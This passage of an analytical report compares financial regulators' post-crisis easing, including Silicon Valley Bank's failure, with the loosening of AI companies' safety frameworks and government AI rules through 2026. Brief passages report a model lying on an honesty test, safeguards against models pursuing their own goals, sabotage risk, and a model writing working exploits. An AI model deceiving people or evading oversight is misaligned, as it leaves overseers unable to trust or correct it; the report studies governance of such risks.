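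Once the public stops paying attention, organised industries have the advantage. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million a year each and saves 100 million households $20 a year each. The rule is worth having, because it saves $2 billion and costs $1 billion. But each bank could spend millions fighting the rule and still save money if it were repealed, while few households would spend an afternoon defending it to save $20. Coffee and McDonnell both rely on this argument, which is the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Coffee thinks the imbalance is even worse for rules against systemic risk, because borrowers and politicians of all parties like easy credit.

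But the imbalance exists every year, so it cannot by itself explain why rules loosen in some years and tighten in others. The same is true of staff moving between agencies and industry. McDonnell lists this as one way regulators come to favour the companies they oversee, since an official who hopes for a bank job has a reason not to offend banks. Dagher gives an example from Spain's boom, when a former regional finance minister who had drafted a law on local savings banks became president of one. Such cases show a conflict of interest, but not how much it changed the rules.

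Optimism varies with the economic cycle, and regulators share it. In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who ran the US agency that oversees futures trading, warned that nobody was supervising a huge market in privately traded derivatives. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposed her. She resigned in 1999, and the next year Congress exempted most of that market from her agency's rules.

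Dagher points out that if officials and voters honestly believe a crash has become less likely, they will see less reason to keep costly rules. Officials can therefore relax rules without being corrupt or lazy. Elections can make this worse. In the model in *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), capable politicians take regulatory risks to show voters their ability, and rules become more procyclical than they should be.

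Budgets also follow the cycle, though less clearly. Dagher found that the number of staff at US financial regulators jumped during the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, then fell back to its earlier level by the mid-2000s, at the height of the housing boom. Some of that fall was reasonable, because agencies had hired many of these people to deal with failed banks. The SEC's budget is better evidence. It stopped growing in real terms just as the stock market began its late-1990s boom, and rose sharply after the crash. In Ireland, however, spending on regulatory staff rose throughout the boom while the government openly favoured "light-touch" regulation, so more staff doesn't always mean stricter regulation.

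These pressures could affect AI regulation too, since a few companies have most of the money and expertise. But McDonnell thinks the link between good times and looser rules is unusually strong in finance, because the same optimism drives both the market and its regulators.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act set stricter standards, including for stress tests and liquidity, for US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little risk. In 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, Congress raised it to $250 billion with votes from both parties. Dagher, writing for ProMarket just after the Senate vote, described the bill as part of a new move towards deregulation.

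Congress did not require all of the easing that followed. As the Federal Reserve explains, the 2018 act let it keep applying enhanced standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed instead sorted large banks into four categories and applied the lightest standards to banks in SVB's range.

SVB's assets then tripled, from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds while interest rates were near record lows. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about 20 percent of its market value if rates rise to 4 percent. A bank with half its assets in such bonds and equity of only 8 percent of assets would lose about 10 percent of its assets and be insolvent at market prices.

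Interest rates rose steeply in 2022. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of SVB's failure. In its summary of his findings, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first. It also said that its own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix the ones they found. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks. The Fed also blamed the easing, which had lowered standards and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. The review found that the Fed's supervisory staff had shrunk by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's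 assets grew by 37 percent. Each supervisor had about 41 percent more assets to watch as a result, and nearly all of that increase was passive erosion.

FedFin (2023), a consultancy's summary of the review, notes that supervisors were reluctant to challenge a bank whose earnings looked strong. Even when they told the Fed's board about SVB in February 2023, they gave no sense of immediate danger.

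Many people dispute how much the easing mattered. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports the view that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, should have caught SVB's problems. The Fed's review called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed the same spring. Neither had a holding company, so the enhanced standards for holding companies had never applied to them. Rising rates and nervous depositors could evidently bring down a bank even without the 2019 rule.

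The old rules would still have made some difference. FedFin reports that the Fed found SVB would have fallen well short of them on both capital and liquidity. A shortfall would not have stopped a run of that size, but it might have forced the bank to change course a year earlier. Evidence about the shift in supervision is weaker. It comes partly from interviews with supervisors, who had a reason to blame their instructions. The bankregblog post *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls these conclusions the review's most "nebulous".

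Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, commissioned a second, independent review. Its initial findings also fault the supervisors. *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they knew of the bank's main weaknesses by mid-2022 at the latest and failed to act appropriately. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the review found deep cultural failures in the Fed's oversight. The review rests mainly on three earlier government reviews, so it adds little independent evidence, and *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) describes doubts about its neutrality.

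Barr wanted stricter rules and Bowman favours lighter ones, and each review fits the policy of the official behind it. Both reviews found, however, that supervisors saw serious problems and did not force the bank to fix them. Weak oversight is therefore a better-supported cause than the higher threshold.

### Bank capital in 2025 and 2026

The bank failures of 2023 led US regulators to propose in July of that year that the largest banks' capital requirements rise by about 16 percent. Banks lobbied hard against the proposal and ran television ads opposing it. In September 2024, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve cut the proposed increase to about 9 percent, but regulators never adopted that version either.

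In November 2025, US regulators then loosened a leverage rule that makes the largest banks hold equity against all their assets, even the safest ones. The change took effect in April 2026. It reduced equity requirements by more than $200 billion at the banks' main subsidiaries, but by less than 2 percent for the groups as a whole. Officials said the old rule had discouraged banks from trading US government bonds, which are among the safest assets. Barr, who was still on the Fed's board, opposed the change.

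In December 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. It was the first cut since the committee set the benchmark in 2015. The committee said banks' assets had become less risky on average, some banks had become less important to the financial system, and measures of risk had improved. Britain had already postponed other international capital rules until 2027 while it waited to see what the United States would do.

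Some of these reasons describe correcting a real fault, such as a leverage rule that discourages banks from holding safe assets. Waiting for the United States looks more like a response to competition. The British argument about less risky assets is harder to judge, because large banks partly use their own models to decide how risky their loans are, and a calm decade can make those models understate risk, as it does with Value-at-Risk.

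Bowman also told staff in late 2025 that the Fed planned to cut its supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that she cites the SVB review as a basis for restructuring the Fed's oversight. A smaller team that concentrates on serious risks could do better than the one that let 31 warnings accumulate at SVB. It could also miss more, and the outcome may not be clear until another period of stress.

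### Correction or erosion?

Some easing after a crisis is an improvement, because legislators in a hurry make mistakes. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, traces the high cost of implementing Dodd-Frank to the act's political origins. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* argues that the act imposed high costs and did little to improve safety. Even Coffee, who regrets the retreat from Dodd-Frank, accepts that Sarbanes-Oxley's audit rules cost small companies too much.

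McDonnell sorts the debate into three positions. In the first, governments overregulate after crises, and later easing only partly corrects the excess. In the second, crises are the only time the public gets the rules it needs, and later easing removes them. He prefers the third, in which governments tighten too much after crises and ease too much later, so that regulation is about right on average but badly timed. He admits the evidence is too weak to settle the matter.

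Part of the difficulty is that nobody can measure safety margins reliably, even in banking. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reports that one measure of global systemic risk was higher than in 2008, despite a decade of reform. It also cites Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, who found that the reforms had made no material difference to key measures of banks' risk-taking. If the new rules did not make banks safer, repealing them might do little harm, but the rules might equally have been too weak.

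Several kinds of evidence would help to tell correction from erosion:

- **Which rules go.** Correction should remove rules that cost a lot and protect little. Over several decades, US regulators dropped limits on the interest that banks could pay depositors but kept deposit insurance and capital requirements, which looks like correction.
- **When they go.** A bad rule is as bad in a slump as in a boom. If officials discover excessive rules only when profits are high, optimism or lobbying is probably helping them.
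- **What the exempted companies do next.** Researchers can compare banks just below a new threshold with banks just above it. If the exempted banks take more risk than before and the others don't, the rule was restraining them.
- **What happens elsewhere.** By 2018, as Coffee observes, the United States was loosening its post-crisis rules and the European Union was not. He credits Europe's fragmented politics, in which no single election can change the direction of policy. Europe had also had a debt crisis of its own after 2008, so its calm was shorter.

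A single decision to relax a rule can both correct excessive strictness and erode a safety margin. In 2018, five years before SVB failed, Coffee wrote that the original $50 billion threshold was probably too low and that the new $250 billion threshold might be too high. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted the banks just above the old one and still covered SVB from 2021.

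## Have AI companies lowered their thresholds or watched less closely?

AI companies write most of their own safety rules, so they can loosen them without asking a legislature. Between September 2023 and June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rewrote their frontier safety frameworks, loosening some rules and tightening others. A revision loosens a framework if it removes a duty or allows something the old text would have prevented. It tightens it if it adds a duty, and clarifies it if it only makes an existing duty easier to understand.

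### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, required a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a trained model. The company later finished one round three days late, reported the lapse, and judged that it had posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter schedule led to rushed, lower-quality tests.

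The longer interval loosened the policy, though perhaps for a good reason. Suppose again that the dangerous level is 100 points, the alert threshold is 80, and a model improves by 12 points a quarter. With quarterly tests, a model that passes at 79 scores 91 at the next test and triggers the alert in time. With six-monthly tests, it reaches 103 before the next test. Anthropic still required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so the longer interval matters mainly for improvements made after training.

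This sequence resembles the one Vaughan found at NASA, where people departed from a standard, judged the departure acceptable and carried on. But a late test is not a sign of danger in the way a burnt O-ring is, and better tests every six months could catch more than hurried tests every three months.

Anthropic made several other changes in its first two revisions of 2025 and the larger one of October 2024:

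| Date | Change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped a required buffer, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, between a model and the next threshold | Loosens | Tests could not predict the buffer with confidence |
| October 2024 | Turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt into a checkpoint that prompts more testing | Loosens | The ability did not need stronger safeguards at that level |
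| October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Tightens | Progress could outpace its ability to assess new risks |
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Tightens | To show which abilities need more than its next level of safeguards |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Loosens | Dangerous abilities do not arrive grouped in levels |
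| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stronger security standard must stop | Loosens | Few employees could steal a model, and the main weapons risk came from large numbers of users |

The buffer was a safety margin in the strict sense, but Anthropic had been unable to measure it, so it gave less protection than it appeared to on paper. The insider exclusion took effect the same month Anthropic first applied the security standard. A company may well learn what a rule should say when it has to follow it, but it also starts paying for the rule then.

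A footnote in the October 2024 policy also made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions. The 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI explains that the second version allowed it whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and Anthropic did not correct them.

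### The end of the pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

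Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress or have a similar effect in another sensitive field. It will delay if it has such a model, no competitor is close, and it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not matched. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. A revision in April 2026 made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to pause.

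Version 3.0 also turned protection against model theft by state-backed hackers into a recommendation for the industry. It removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in its new policy. It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was doing some of the work that the threshold would have required.

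Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that the old rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if reaching a threshold would force a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to find that no model has reached it, so a strict rule can lead them to measure capabilities less rigorously.

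Other parts of version 3.0 tightened the policy. Anthropic must now publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and the report must cover some models that only its own staff use. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if the company justifies a decision largely by comparing its risks with those of its rivals. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is better than its own and could be adopted at similar cost. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the risk reports.

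GovAI found that Anthropic's rewrite lowered no safeguard already in place, but noted that the company still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from public reports. The rewrite loosened promises about future models, and most of the new duties concern disclosure, so outsiders can see more of what the company does but have less assurance that it will stop.

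### OpenAI and the most careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the first version from December 2023, sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI says it will halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

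A new clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose three companies with this clause each block 95 percent of attempts to misuse a dangerous model, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model that blocks 50 percent. If the three judge that the fourth has already created most of the risk, the clause could let them all lower their rates to 60 percent. They could not go below 50 percent, because the clause sets the minimum at the level of the most careless developer.

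OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. It argued that this risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm: thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would rely instead on rules against political manipulation and on investigations of misuse. This loosened the framework, because no level of persuasive ability now triggers its safeguards.

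Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework. Both companies had seen much the same public record of AI incidents, so the lack of a disaster does not by itself explain OpenAI's choice.

The other changes were mixed. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and thresholds, which tightened or at least clarified the rules. It moved nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics, where they no longer have their own thresholds. It said that it could not properly study nuclear weapons outside classified settings, and that it did not yet understand the autonomy risks well enough. It also dropped the terms "low" and "medium" risk, which it said had not affected how it applied the framework.

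Stelling and colleagues also point out that the 2023 version included a dedicated programme for identifying new kinds of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete. They found no company that now commits to such a process.

OpenAI gave four reasons for the 2025 revision: stronger models would need more planning, it was releasing models more often, more companies were building advanced AI, and it had gained experience. It said its models had until then been safe to release because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. It also wrote that significant safeguards may be needed against harms that have never happened, which means a clean record would not by itself justify relaxing them.

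OpenAI's framework also guards against a shifting baseline. It compares how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon with how much the tools available in 2021 would. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's, every model might seem to add little danger, even if the total increase was large.

### Google DeepMind's less specific rules

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found that several passages had become weaker or less specific:

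| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists sources, such as misuse incidents and continued testing | Mentions monitoring in general |
| The argument that a model is safe | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if necessary |
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–24, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
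| Cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Rivals' models | Not a factor in release decisions | The company may consider how much risk it adds to theirs |
| Internal oversight | Names three councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

All six changes loosen the text, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for them. For example, if AI research doubled in speed, the new pace would always count as an acceleration against a 2020–24 baseline, but it would stop counting as one against "historical rates" if the company later counted the faster years as history.

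The framework also became stricter in places. Google DeepMind added rules on manipulation, misaligned models, and models that only its own staff use. Its April 2026 revision added a set of lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

### How outside reviewers judged the changes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous levels. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

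Anthropic came first with a C+, a score of 2.66 out of 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The texts support the finding on pause pledges, but some of the four companies retreated further than others. Anthropic removed its general pledge, while OpenAI kept a promise to halt but added a condition that could weaken it. The grades are less precise evidence because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and the institute could not verify what companies reported about themselves.

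Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Axios quotes a reply from only one company, Mistral, which was not one of the four. Mistral argued that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls.

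For SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues mainly scored the frameworks themselves. The twelve companies scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing text on every point would score 51 percent. The benchmark was deliberately demanding because it came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

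These scores cannot show whether a company has become more careful over time. Anthropic, for example, received full marks for specifying how often it tests its models, although it had doubled the interval between tests. The scores suggest that many frameworks had little precise content to loosen. A company can apply a vague threshold more leniently without changing its wording, so comparing versions of the text will not reveal the change.

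### How companies applied their rules

Three releases between August 2025 and February 2026 raised doubts about whether companies were following their frameworks. Gallagher, writing about the findings of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes all three:

- **xAI** published a rule in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said that the rule did not apply to a coding model.
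- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as High in cybersecurity. It acknowledged that its protections against the model acting on harmful goals of its own might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.
- **Google** released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system in the same month without publishing a new risk evaluation. The system scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied, then that it had done additional ones.

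OpenAI's argument has some basis in the text, but not much. The framework requires protections against misaligned models for large-scale internal use of any model that is High in cybersecurity. It mentions long-range autonomy only in the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to test for.

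None of these releases is known to have caused serious harm. Under Rasmussen's model, that might itself be a problem, because a company that breaks its rules without consequence has less reason to follow them next time. But three disputed cases, chosen by a watchdog looking for violations, cannot show how often companies follow their rules.

### Testing times and safety teams

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

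If testers working at a steady rate find half of a model's dangerous abilities in two months, they will find about 6 percent in the first week. Automated testing would have to be almost nine times as fast to find half in a week. That speedup is possible for a test that consists of thousands of standard questions, but less likely for one that depends on an expert thinking of a new way to misuse the model.

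OpenAI's 2025 framework, published in the same month, splits testing in a similar way. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and slower work, such as attacks by experts or laboratory studies, follows if the company's safety advisers ask for it. OpenAI linked this design to more frequent releases, which new training methods had made possible. The time spent testing each model can therefore fall even if the company does as much testing in total.

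The timing of testing also matters. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing was timed relative to internal use, so its rivals may do the same or worse.

OpenAI has also closed several safety teams. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company closed a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024, and another that promoted its mission in February 2026. It said members would continue their work elsewhere in the company.

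A reorganisation can spread safety work through a company or leave nobody responsible for it. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how many people did the work before and after, how much computing power they had and whether they could still delay a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews models and a board committee that oversees its decisions, but the company's leaders can reject the group's advice. These closures are evidence, but not proof, of weaker oversight at one company.

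### How people supervise coding agents

Users also provide some of the oversight of AI. The user of a coding agent can approve each action, such as editing a file or running a program, or let the agent act without asking. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

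Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next. Many experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step in advance and begun to watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong. This seems different from the laboratory experiments, in which people who see no disaster stop guarding against one.

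This could be better supervision. A user who has to approve 200 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it. Someone who watches the overall direction of the work might notice a mistake that no single approval request would have revealed.

Experienced users may also be supervising less closely than the percentages suggest. If they give the agent longer tasks, each turn contains more actions. Suppose new users' turns contain 10 actions on average and experienced users' turns contain 30. New users would then interrupt once every 200 actions, and experienced users once every 333. Interruption also comes too late for some mistakes. A programmer can undo a bad edit, but may not be able to recover a deleted database.

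The data cannot show why people changed their behaviour. Those who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users. Those who stayed may have learned, correctly, which tasks it does well. To identify complacency, researchers would need to compare the errors that new and experienced users let through, preferably on the same tasks.

### Stronger safeguards without a disaster

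Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, when it activated a set of safeguards known as ASL-3. They include software that scans users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and stricter security against theft of the model. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not establish whether its models had passed the relevant threshold. It reports that some other companies have adopted similar filters for biological weapons.

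In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

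The Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking, so it did not require this restriction on that basis. GovAI notes that version 3.0 had removed the earlier policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Anthropic has a separate legal compliance framework that does include cyberattacks. Still, two months after loosening its best-known safety policy, the company was stricter in practice than that policy required.

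Both decisions are evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which only serious incidents lead to tightening. Anthropic acted because tests showed, or could not rule out, a dangerous ability. Tests can therefore prompt some of the tightening that an incident would. They may be less effective for dangers that are harder to demonstrate, because a list of working attacks on common software is far more persuasive than an ambiguous result from a biology laboratory.

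### Was it quiet or competition?

Companies mostly cite competition to explain why they loosened their promises. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an absence of incidents as a reason for the changes above.

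The order of events also suggests that companies were responding to one another's rules. Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind allowed comparisons with rivals' risks in September 2025. With only three cases, though, the order could be a coincidence.

Cost also explains a good deal. If cost drives erosion, companies should drop expensive protections first, as Anthropic did. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found affordable, and gave up its commitment to far more expensive security that it might not have achieved alone. The duties it added, such as risk reports, cost much less than a pause.

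Neither company cited the lack of serious incidents, but that proves little, since no company would want to announce that it was relaxing because it had been lucky. Competition is a more respectable reason to give. The lack of incidents could also have had an indirect effect. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models approached the highest thresholds, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. It says this did not happen because test results were ambiguous and the political climate was anti-regulatory. A major accident might have changed that climate, so the lack of one may be partly why Anthropic and its competitors have no common rule.

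The period may also have included a serious incident. The Future of Life Institute cites reports linking Anthropic's technology to a US strike in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said he did not know how the system had been used, but that a human had made the final decision. The strike would count as a serious incident under the definition used here if AI contributed materially to it.

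Competition and cost are the best-supported explanations for the largest changes, and the lack of serious incidents probably made those changes easier. A firmer answer would require comparing calm and troubled periods, which was not possible in the frameworks' short history until the incidents of July 2026. Competition also intensified as the calm continued, so their effects would be hard to separate even with much better data.

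The companies mostly loosened promises about safeguards for models that did not yet exist, so the changes removed little protection at the time. But the old frameworks required protection to rise as models became more dangerous. Without that requirement, a company's margin can later shrink through passive erosion even if it keeps every current safeguard.

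## Have governments eased AI rules and oversight in the absence of a disaster?

Between 2023 and July 2026, governments had no AI disaster to respond to, except perhaps the disputed strike in Iran. If the absence of disasters weakens public rules, we would expect governments to have eased theirs during this period. The US federal government and the European Union did, but three American states passed the country's first laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and each later law was stricter than the one before it in at least one respect.

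### Federal rules in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required companies that trained AI models using more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois. He could end the reporting requirement without Congress because it had never been written into a statute.

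In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* describes a shift in focus from safety to American dominance of AI standards. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, now lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

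But the change is smaller than the new name suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models before release for risks involving hacking and biological and chemical weapons. techyes' *Trump ai executive order* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026.

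Federal officials also tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned state AI regulation for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These efforts had not overturned any of the three state laws on catastrophic risk by July 2026.

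Federal policy changed direction in the spring of 2026, after reports about the hacking abilities of new models such as Claude Mythos. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House called off a signing ceremony for a new order at the last moment, when technology executives had already arrived. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* attributes the postponement to worries about American competitiveness. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

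The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets a developer give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order bars using its review process to create a licensing system.

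The June order is stricter than having no federal rule, but it is less clear whether it is stricter than the 2023 order. The 2023 order mainly required companies to give officials information about their models. Sharing is now voluntary, but companies that take part give officials the model itself. Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works because officials finalised the details in August and had still not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) also mentions reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

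### Europe's postponements

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control medical devices. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the timetable in November 2025. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028.

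The delay could last much longer for some systems, because a company that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can generally keep selling that design without meeting the new duties. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring stand-alone systems to market under this exemption. The regulation also weakened employers' duty to make sure staff understand AI well enough, and now requires only measures to support their learning.

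The same regulation adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on non-consensual images to a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. Legislators thus added a ban where AI had visibly harmed people and postponed rules meant to prevent harms that had caused less alarm. This fits the hypothesis well, but the ban was also popular and affected few legitimate businesses, while the high-risk duties are expensive for many companies.

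The postponement did not weaken the EU's main rules for frontier models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, keeps its powers. Since August 2025, companies whose models pose systemic risk have had to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under its safety chapter, companies produce a written framework, assess risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

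The AI Office could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the maximum fine for most breaches of the AI Act as €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Some European legislators already thought the EU's rules were too weak. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* describes a May 2026 debate in which they called for urgent action on the security risks of models such as Mythos.

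The international AI summits also moved away from safety. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, and at the next one, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and US vice-president JD Vance said there that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. The summits make no binding rules, so the change removed little protection directly, but it reduced pressure on companies to make new promises.

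### Three state laws

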